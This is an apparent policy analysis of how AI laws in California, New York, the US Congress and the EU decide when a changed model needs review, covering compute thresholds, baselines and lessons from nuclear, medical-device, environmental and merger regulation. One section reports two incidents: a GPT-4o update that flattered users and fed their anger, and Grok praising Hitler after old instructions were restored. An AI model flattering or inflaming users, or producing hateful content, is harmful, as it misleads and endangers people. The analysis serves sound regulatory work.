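New York's RAISE Act is slightly stricter than California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified", while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" that decision. The laws differ more in the power they give regulators. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including on further reporting, so it could probably set minimum criteria.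 California's Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations to change three definitions, which don't include "substantially modified".

xAI's safety frameworks show how little the Californian rule guarantees. The framework that xAI (2025) published to comply with SB 53 contains no test for when a model has been substantially modified. The framework that replaced it (xAI, 2026) commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. Between these assessments, the company "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when new uses materially increase risk, or when it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk has changed. These are sensible occasions for a test, but "may" leaves the company free to skip it.

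The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has the best test. A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Kwon and Casper point out that the Code lists extra tools and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer a request) as changes that can require an update. A serious incident can also require one, so the test covers new information as well as new versions. Under the Code, a developer making a deliberate change should finish the assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version.

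OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts this test for models covered by the EU AI Act. It is also the company's framework for California, but it gives no separate test for California's phrase. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code, or the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception is risky because launches get delayed, and customers often keep using the old model after the new one is released.

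The FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives covers only a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature. Read literally, this wording leaves out retraining. A developer could make a model much better at biology, sell it through the same interface, and argue that its deployment had not changed.

The developer might still have to report if the retrained version counted as a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define that word either. Its rule for adding up training compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters thought retraining could qualify. The Under Secretary's criteria, due 180 days after enactment, would have to go through the usual public notice and comment. But a rule cannot safely broaden a definition that Congress wrote too narrowly, so the bill should refer to a significant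 change in the model or in how it is deployed.

### Compute, test scores and changes in use

Whoever writes the criteria can measure the technical change, the change in test results, or the change in what people can do with the model. The table applies each measure to six hypothetical updates. The compute test is whether the update used more than a third of the original training compute, the threshold the European Commission uses when someone other than the original developer modifies a model.

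| Update | Added compute | Test scores | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run to add new languages | Caught | Probably missed | Missed, unless it brings in new users |
| A little extra training on chemistry | Missed | Caught, if the tests cover chemistry | Missed |
| Ten times more inference compute per answer | Missed | Caught, if testers use the new setting | Caught |
| Memory that carries over between conversations | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
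| Access to users' email and payments | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Opening a limited release to the public | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Added compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but it misses five of the six updates.

Test scores come closest to what the law cares about, but they are noisy. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of 200 difficult questions correctly. The standard error of that score is:

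√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

That is 3.5 percentage points. If testers compare two versions using separate sets of 200 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 10 points. They would need about 740 questions per version to clearly distinguish a 5-point rise from chance. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the noise, but a score still shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. OpenAI's framework treats such results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools and prompts may reveal more.

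A trigger based on use is the easiest to apply, since the developer always knows when it has connected a model to email or opened it to the public. But companies add features constantly, and most of them are harmless, so this trigger works best as a first filter. A change in use, or any further training, would lead to a short set of tests, and only a poor result would lead to a full review. NEPA's environmental assessment similarly screens projects whose effects are uncertain.

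### Two updates that went wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model flatter people, encourage impulsive decisions and feed their anger.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. According to the account it published a week later, the automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery. The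 next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Grok update in July 2025 involved no training. Late on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplied instructions to the Grok account on the social network X. The change mistakenly restored old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok soon began praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic claims. xAI switched off the account's replies after about 16 hours.

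xAI's public explanation describes no test of the change before it went live. Afterwards, the company removed instructions in turn to find which ones had caused the behaviour, deleted the old code and ran new tests of the whole system. The underlying language model had not changed, so restoring an earlier set of weights would have done nothing.

Neither update came near the level of catastrophic risk in the state laws, and a full catastrophic risk review would be an unreasonable demand each time a chatbot becomes too agreeable. But the two updates are good evidence about which tests work. A compute threshold would have missed both. A rule based on scores for dangerous abilities would have missed them too, because the models became worse behaved without becoming more capable. So would a test based on use, because people had access to the same products as before.

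The missing category is a change to safeguards. Both of xAI's frameworks list system prompts among the safeguards that stop Grok from helping with serious crimes, so editing a few lines of text can remove a safeguard. Running a short set of automated tests before any such edit goes live would take little time and might well have caught Grok's behaviour.

### Which version to compare with

Any test based on the size of a change also needs a baseline. Suppose a developer gives each version of a model a risk score, the law requires a new review when the score rises by 50 percent, and five updates in a row each add 12 percent. After n updates, the score is:

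Score = 100 × 1.12^n

| Version | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed at release | 100 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 112 | 12% | 12% |
| Update 2 | 125 | 12% | 25% |
| Update 3 | 140 | 12% | 40% |
| Update 4 | 157 | 12% | 57%, so review is due |
| Update 5 | 176 | 12% | 12%, after the review of update 4 |

If the law compares each version with the one before it, no update needs a review, even though a year of monthly updates would almost quadruple the score. If it compares each version with the last reviewed version, the fourth update needs a review before release, and the developer would do three reviews a year at this pace.

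None of the three US texts clearly defines the baseline for measuring a change. The Californian and New York laws refer to a modified version of an "existing" model, which could mean the one released last week. Kwon and Casper warn that the EU Code has a similar weakness, because a developer can call each small change immaterial on its own. OpenAI's six-monthly check is for changes in capabilities "since the last update". In context this probably means the last update of the report, which would be the right baseline. A few extra words would rule out the other possible reading, the last update of the model.

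The developer also has to keep a working copy of the last reviewed version. Tests change as models improve, and scores from different tests cannot be compared, so somebody has to run both versions through the same test. Each danger needs its own score, because an average could show no change if a model's cyber abilities rise by 60 percent while it becomes harder to misuse in biology.

Risk can keep growing even if each update is compared with the right baseline. Reviewers could find each time that the model was only about 50% riskier than the last one reviewed, so updates need an absolute limit, just as open releases do.

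### How nuclear plants and medical software handle changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with the same problem for decades. A power plant's operator may replace thousands of parts and procedures over the plant's life, and the Commission could not approve each one in advance. Under the Commission's rule, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator decides which changes need approval by answering eight questions about the plant's safety analysis.

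Four of the questions ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the analysis already covers. Two more ask whether it could cause a new type of accident, or a failure with a different result. The last two cover changes to the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and to the methods of analysis. If any answer is "yes", the operator must get a licence amendment before making the change. Otherwise the operator can go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the Commission a summary at least every two years.

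Industry guidance that the Commission has endorsed gives a number for "minimal" when a change would raise the radiation dose from an accident. The increase may not exceed 10 percent of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. If the estimate is 40 and the limit is 100, the first change can add up to 6. The gap is then 54, so the next can add only 5.4. After n changes of the maximum size, the estimate is:

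Dose = 100 − 60 × 0.9^n

Five changes bring the total to about 65. The baseline moves with each change, as in the weaker version of the AI example, but each permitted step is smaller than the last and the total can never reach the limit. An AI law could use this method if regulators agreed on the limit, but they have not yet done so for any of the main dangers.

The questions about new types of accident would be the most useful for AI. Giving a chatbot access to bank accounts, for example, makes a new kind of harm possible, even though it might not change any existing risk score. But the rule depends on a detailed safety analysis that the Commission examined before the plant opened. An AI developer usually writes its own report, which nobody has to approve, and if that report is weak, the eight questions would not achieve much. The two-year interval is far too long for a model that changes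 every month.

The Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally a company needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works poorly for AI software, because its makers want to retrain it as new data arrive. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without seeking clearance again, as long as it follows the plan.

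A frontier developer's plan might cover monthly retraining with a fixed method, and set a maximum score on each dangerous ability and a minimum score on each safeguard. Any update outside the plan would need its own review. If OpenAI had had a plan that listed its older training methods, the GPT-4o update would have needed a review even though its scores looked fine, because the reward based on users' ratings was a new method.

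The comparison has limits, because a medical device has a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in a scan, and the agency can check each change against that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to check against, so a plan could cover routine retraining but not every new use that customers find. Someone independent would also need to approve the plan, or the developer would be setting its own criteria, as it does in California.

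### Emergency safety fixes

Some updates should not wait for a review. If attackers find a prompt that makes a model give instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer should block it within hours. SB 53's reporting rule has no exception for urgent fixes. A developer can exempt such fixes in its own criteria, but a regulator's stricter definition could delay them by accident.

Companies that run nuclear plants may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate way of doing so within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the step, and the company must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical, within an hour at most.

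An AI developer could make an urgent fix first, then notify the regulator within 72 hours and complete the tests within two weeks. The 72-hour limit matches the FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. This exception should cover only changes that restrict the model, such as a new filter, narrower access or a return to a version that has already passed review. Otherwise companies would be tempted to put new features into an "emergency" release.

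A fix meant to restrict a model can still create new problems. Reverting to an older version may bring back a weakness the developer had since repaired. Retraining is riskier, because Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. A filter acts outside the model and is easy to remove, so the developer should normally use one first and test any retraining before release.

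## Deciding which models are covered

No event is enough on its own to trigger a review, because small models are also trained, released and updated. A student who puts a translation model online has released it to outsiders, as OpenAI does with a new flagship model. Each trigger therefore needs a threshold that determines which models it covers, and legislators have based theirs on compute, capability or spending. Developers can estimate compute before training but can measure capability only afterwards. Spending appears in a company's accounts at every stage of a model's development.

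### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate the compute of its main training run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Predicting a token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula uses active weights because many large models send each token through only part of the network. A model with 3 trillion weights might use 400 billion of them for each token.

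If a developer trains that model on 40 trillion tokens, the main run takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4 percent below 10^26 operations, and reinforcement learning could easily make up the difference. The model uses two operations per active weight to write each token of a practice answer, and training on that token takes another six. The total reaches 10^26 after 1.25 trillion tokens of practice. A developer that left out the operations used to write the answers could use about 1.7 trillion tokens before its count reached 10^26.

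If chips cost $2 an hour and run at the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million and 10^25 about $14 million. A company is unlikely to spend either sum without noticing, and a regulator can check the total against the chips the company reserved.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists these advantages but warns that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The paper also traces the American figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10^26 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a fuller technical definition. The order set a lower figure, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act kept 10^26 but have no lower figure for biology. The EU chose 10^25.

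### What the count includes

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count post-training as well as the main training run, but neither mentions synthetic data (training data generated by another model) or abandoned training runs.

Casper and colleagues would count both, because a developer could otherwise move much of its work into whatever the law doesn't count. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended not counting discarded branches.

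The table applies both approaches to an imagined project.

| Activity | Operations | Counts under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act? | Counts under Casper and colleagues' principles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 10^24 | Yes | No, if the developer can show that it adds no ability |
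| Writing synthetic data with an older model | 10^25 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Two abandoned runs | 2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Total | | 8.6 × 10^25, if the last two do not count | 1.15 × 10^26 |

The same model is below the threshold by one method and above it by the other. The broader count is harder to cheat but also harder to carry out. If one synthetic dataset helps to train five models, somebody must decide whether to count all of it or a fifth of it towards each model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear, such as basic research that later helps a model. They would require an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption and that an auditor could check.

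They would also exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others. This would exclude a student who fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model on a single chip, whom a literal reading of the FRONTIER Act might cover. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting it.

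Some training operations improve a model more than others, so even a complete count of them can be a poor measure of its ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. That training appeared to improve the model far more per operation than further pre-training would have. A law that adds the two kinds of compute together will underestimate the ability of models that have had a lot of reasoning training.

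### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave figures on how the company's models had improved and also discussed compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took considerably fewer.

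The importance of this statement depends on what Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. So Anthropic did not get below 10^26 merely by leaving out those stages. It is less clear whether the company counted synthetic data or discarded runs. Kaplan was describing single training runs, and he noted separately that experiments and synthetic data still need enormous amounts of compute. Some of these models might therefore exceed 10^26 by Casper and colleagues' method.

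SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't clearly require that method. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model with a total of 8 × 10^25 is not a frontier model and needs no report, however capable it is. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but the laws don't require reports on several of its other models. The laws wouldn't cover a competitor that never exceeded 10^26 at all.

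In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note posted by Willison (2025). OpenAI, however, used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than the model before it, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Kaplan now thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

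Anthropic has a stake in how legislators respond, but its disclosure doesn't obviously make things easier for the company. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the law.

### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, the compute it will take after t years is:

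C = 10^26 / 6^t

If C is 10^25, then t = log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years. After two years, the same ability takes about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost under $4 million at today's chip prices. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the number of operations needed would still fall tenfold in just 2.1 years.

This calculation probably oversimplifies by assuming that every developer benefits equally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A company training at 10^25 may therefore get most of the benefit, while one training at 10^21 gets little. But 10^25 is the range that matters most for these laws, so the problem with a threshold of 10^26 remains.

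Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold but may not lower it. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted, and must choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. By the first two-yearly review, a dangerous ability could take one thirty-sixth as much compute, and only Congress could lower the threshold in response.

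A sensible reason to allow increases in the threshold is that, as chips get cheaper, more small firms will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and some of their models will be far behind the frontier. The threshold should follow the frontier if the law is meant to cover the few most capable models of each year. If the law is meant to cover any model that could help somebody build a weapon, the threshold should fall as less computation is needed to train such a model. The bill's stated purpose is to cover catastrophic risk, so its regulator should be able to move the threshold either way.

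California has a better, though slow, procedure. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend a lower threshold, but legislators would have to pass it. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

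### Using capability as the threshold

A capability threshold would avoid the problem of efficiency because it measures what a model can do, which is much closer to the danger. The June 2026 executive order takes this approach, using the NSA's classified cyber benchmark to determine which models it covers.

The approach is circular, since somebody must test a model to learn whether it needs testing. A developer that does not want its model reviewed has little reason to ask for the first test, and it can decline under the voluntary order. Under a mandatory law, officials would need some other way to decide which of thousands of models to review, and the obvious choices are compute and spending.

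Because the benchmark is classified, developers cannot train a model to pass it, but they also cannot work out in advance whether the order will cover their model, and outsiders cannot check the NSA's decision. The benchmark therefore does badly on early notice and outside verification, which are criteria California must consider.

Having to test a model to decide whether to test it is less of a problem if the first test is short. An AI regulator could use a day of automated tests to decide whether a model needs a month of expert examination, much as US agencies use NEPA's environmental assessment to decide whether a project needs a full environmental impact statement. A quick test will underestimate some models' capabilities, particularly if the developer submits a version with few tools or poor instructions, so the threshold for a full review should be well below the score that would cause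 alarm.

Biden's executive order also described capability in words. It covered models that performed very well at dangerous tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. This wording would include a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it. But "high levels of performance" is too vague for a developer to apply with confidence, which is why the order needed a placeholder compute threshold.

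A threshold based on training loss, like the perplexity measure OpenAI proposed, would give an answer earlier than other capability tests, because testers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds, and 机器之心 gives the figures he uses:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
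|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 and miss o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could make the loss look worse by changing how it ends the pre-training run, with almost no harm to the final product. The developer could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making a worse product or lying.

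That argument is convincing for an index built from public benchmarks, because companies want customers to see high scores. It is weaker for a private test of dangerous abilities, where a low score does not hurt the developer commercially, so somebody independent should run such a test. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index and other measures. Using loss this way makes sense because it is available before a model starts the riskier stage of training.

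### Revenue and spending tiers

The FRONTIER Act uses financial tiers to set how much a developer must do. The tiers are based on the previous 36 months and count affiliates as part of the same company.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A report on each frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly outside audit of compliance |
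| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

SB 53 has a simpler test. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee had earlier proposed $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

Financial tiers are easy to apply at any stage because companies have to keep accounts anyway. Outsiders can sometimes check a company's spending. Epoch AI used IPO documents from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to work out what they spent on computing for research and development. For a private company, officials would need the power to demand its accounts.

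Because the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both financial tests, it could miss a well-funded research company. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent $3 billion on AI and had no customers would exceed the spending minimum threefold. But without $50 million in revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer and would need no safety framework. Such a company may also have the strongest reasons to keep its models for internal use. SB 53's revenue test has the same weakness, which a rule based on spending alone would correct.

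Another drawback of the bill's definition of spending is that it includes money for security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly. The effect is probably small for a company of that size, but Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risk would remove it.

The tiers also depend on the compute threshold, because they apply only to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending would pass both financial tests for the highest tier, but if all its models stayed at 8 × 10^25 operations, it would owe no reports, no framework and no outside assessment. Anthropic's statement suggests this could realistically happen, so the financial tiers cannot make up for a compute threshold that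 is too high. One answer is to base more duties on the company's size and fewer on the model.

### Combining the measures

Legislators can require a model to meet two tests or only one of them, and the choice greatly affects which models are covered. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped this alternative and added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the earlier version would have kept covering capable models even if efficiency gains reduced the compute needed to train them, while the final version excluded models that were cheap to train.

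The table applies these rules to two imagined models. The small model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, costs $42 million and performs as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. The cheap model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but chip prices have halved, so it costs only $83 million.

| Rule | Small model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act: compute above 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |
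| SB 1047, May 2024: compute above 10^26, or equivalent performance | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version: compute above 10^26 and cost above $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act: compute above 10^25, or a decision by the Commission | Covered | Covered |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model below it after considering the model's benchmark results, training data, number of users and other factors. This flexibility makes coverage harder to predict, but a developer whose model is well below the threshold will generally know if that model is unusually capable.

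Casper and colleagues would cover any model that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Human-written training data is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer that switches between them to get below one threshold may therefore exceed the other.

Compute is still the best first filter, despite its faults. It is the only one of the three measures that can identify a model before training, so any duty that applies at that stage has to rely on it. It also spares nearly everyone who trains small models from testing. A threshold of 10^26 now misses some of the models that matter most, but lowering the figure and adding a second test would be better than abandoning compute.

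A workable law could require developers to give notice of any training run expected to exceed 10^25 operations, counting those used for synthetic data and abandoned runs. The developer would then give the model a short set of standard tests after pre-training and again after post-training. A poor result on any test would lead to a full review. So would a total above 10^26 operations, since a model that large may have abilities the short tests miss. Officials could also require a review of a smaller model if they had evidence that it was dangerous. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million, so the law would cover some fairly small companies, but most would only have to give notice and do a few days of testing.

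## Splitting a project to avoid review

Any threshold gives a developer a reason to divide its work so that no part exceeds the limit. NEPA lawyers call this segmentation. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes it as an agency dividing one project into several to make the expected environmental effects look smaller.

### The logging road

The best-known case concerned a gravel road in Idaho. Congress had created wilderness areas on both sides of the Jersey Jack area of Nezperce National Forest but left the area itself open to logging. In 1981 the Forest Service approved a road to reach the timber. Its environmental assessment covered only the road and found no significant impact. Over the next year and a half it approved two timber sales, each with its own assessment and the same finding. Nobody had assessed the combined effects of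 the road and the logging, although the area lay on a recovery corridor for the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

Ranchers, hunters, conservation groups and others sued. The trial judge thought that a joint environmental impact statement for the road and the timber sales would require "needless speculation" about the sales. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and required the agency to finish a joint statement before approving the road. The sales depended on the road, and the agency would not have built it "but for the contemplated timber sales", according to a passage quoted in a summary of the case by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. A regional forester had also written that the next sales depended on finishing parts of the road early.

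The Forest Service had counted the timber as a benefit when it justified the cost of the road, yet it argued that it could not foresee the later activity well enough to assess the harm. The Atomic Energy Commission had done the same in the breeder reactor case. Three years after the ruling against the Forest Service, the same court found that the agency had violated NEPA again, over a road and timber sales in Montana, according to ELR's digest of *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*.

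### Tests for joining projects

American courts have used three overlapping tests. One of them, the connected actions test, came from the Council on Environmental Quality's former regulations. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

The independent utility test is whether each project would have gone ahead without the other. Perkins Coie describes how the Ninth Circuit applied it to a private wind farm and an access road across federal land. The developer could have reached the site over private land, so the government had to review the road but not the wind farm.

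The cumulative effect test applies whether or not one project needs the other. In *Kleppe*, the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. For example, two timber sales in different valleys may be commercially unrelated, but together they could drive wolves out of a forest.

These tests have weakened. The Council has withdrawn its regulations and, in nonbinding guidance issued in September 2025, told agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). Kranz and Perls warn that *Seven County* blurs the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation, because courts must now defer to agencies on where one project ends. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent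 NEPA Case Law (2025)*, list four appeals that year in which opponents alleged segmentation. The agency won all four, twice because it had no authority over the other facility.

A court would probably decide *Thomas* the same way today, since the Forest Service controlled both the road and the sales. But legislators who want an AI law to prohibit segmentation should say so in the statute, because courts might not infer such a rule.

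### The European cases

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment lets member states set size thresholds for many kinds of project. The EU Court of Justice has limited this freedom in several cases.

*Commission v Ireland* (1999) concerned an Irish rule that required an assessment for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. Companies had mechanised and expanded small-scale extraction, and valuable bogs were disappearing, but no peat project had ever needed an assessment. The court held that a threshold may not exempt a whole class of projects that have significant effects when taken together, and that nobody may get around the directive by splitting projects.

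*Commission v Spain* (2004) concerned a section of about 13 kilometres on the railway between Valencia and Tarragona. The court reasoned that if it judged such a section alone, a government could avoid assessing any long railway by building it in short pieces. A 2009 case concerned a power line between Italy and Austria. Only about 7 kilometres of it lay in Austria, where the threshold for assessment was 15 kilometres. The court held that Austria still had to assess its section because the whole line was well over the threshold.

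The court looked at the effect of dividing a project and did not require proof of a bad motive. This approach suits AI because a developer may have good technical reasons for dividing its work. The power line case would be useful if a company trained a base model in one state and finished it in another, since each state might see only part of a frontier model.

### How companies respond to thresholds

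The best evidence that thresholds change behaviour comes from US mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the government before completing a merger above a certain size, then wait 10 to 30 days. In 2001 an amendment raised the main threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studies the effects of that change.

He compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. A general boom in deals should have affected all four categories, but the exemption should mainly have encouraged companies to buy their competitors, because officials are most likely to challenge those deals.

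The sample covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Same-industry mergers rose sharply, but only among the newly exempt deals. *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year, and excluding software companies or very large deals hardly changes that estimate.

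In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the threshold changed behaviour but objects that the data cannot show harm, because the industry categories are usually much broader than real markets and companies may only have been avoiding paperwork or mistaken enforcement. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann later answered part of this objection with data on kidney dialysis clinics. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent.

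Other studies examine behavior closer to splitting a project. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) reports that many firms manage the size of their deals to stay under the threshold. This unusual pattern moved with the threshold each year and did not appear in hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 change to a shift towards companies that make repeated acquisitions, though that doesn't prove they were dividing larger deals.

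Companies below a threshold may also become more secretive. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001, the number of deals with an undisclosed price rose nearly 50 percent relative to those with a published price. An AI developer just under a compute threshold would have a similar reason not to publish its training figures.

Developers of physical projects respond to limits too. Until the end of 2025, solar farms in England above 50 megawatts needed consent from the national government instead of the local council, and developers proposed many farms of 49.9 megawatts.

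AI developers would probably try less hard to avoid SB 53 than the merger evidence suggests, because officials can sue to stop a merger, while SB 53 only requires a report. The incentive to avoid review would be much closer to that in merger law if officials could block a model's release.

### Ways of dividing an AI project

Most ways of dividing an AI project also have an ordinary engineering or business purpose.

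| Division | Ordinary reason for it | How it could avoid review |
|---|---|---|
| Counting training stages separately | Engineers plan some post-training only after testing the base model | Each stage is below the threshold, though the total is not |
| Spreading work over affiliates or contractors | Specialist firms have skills the developer lacks | No single company has trained a frontier model |
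| Starting from another firm's weights | It saves the cost of the main training run | The second firm counts only its own work |
| Distilling a larger model | Customers want a cheaper and faster model | The smaller model's own training takes little compute |
| Calling operational use research | One task can be both | The company reports no internal use |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already address the first kind of split by counting later training together with the original run, but the other ways of splitting a project leave larger gaps.

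The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, groups affiliates when it measures revenue and spending. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A subsidiary that spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $10 million itself could then argue that it was not a large frontier developer, however rich its parent was. This looks like a drafting slip, and SB 53 avoids it by covering both direct and indirect control.

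The bill's compute count includes later training by "the developer" but doesn't mention affiliates or contractors. A court might attribute a contractor's work to the company that ordered it, but the bill should make this explicit. Casper and colleagues would treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would also cover a joint project between companies that don't control each other.

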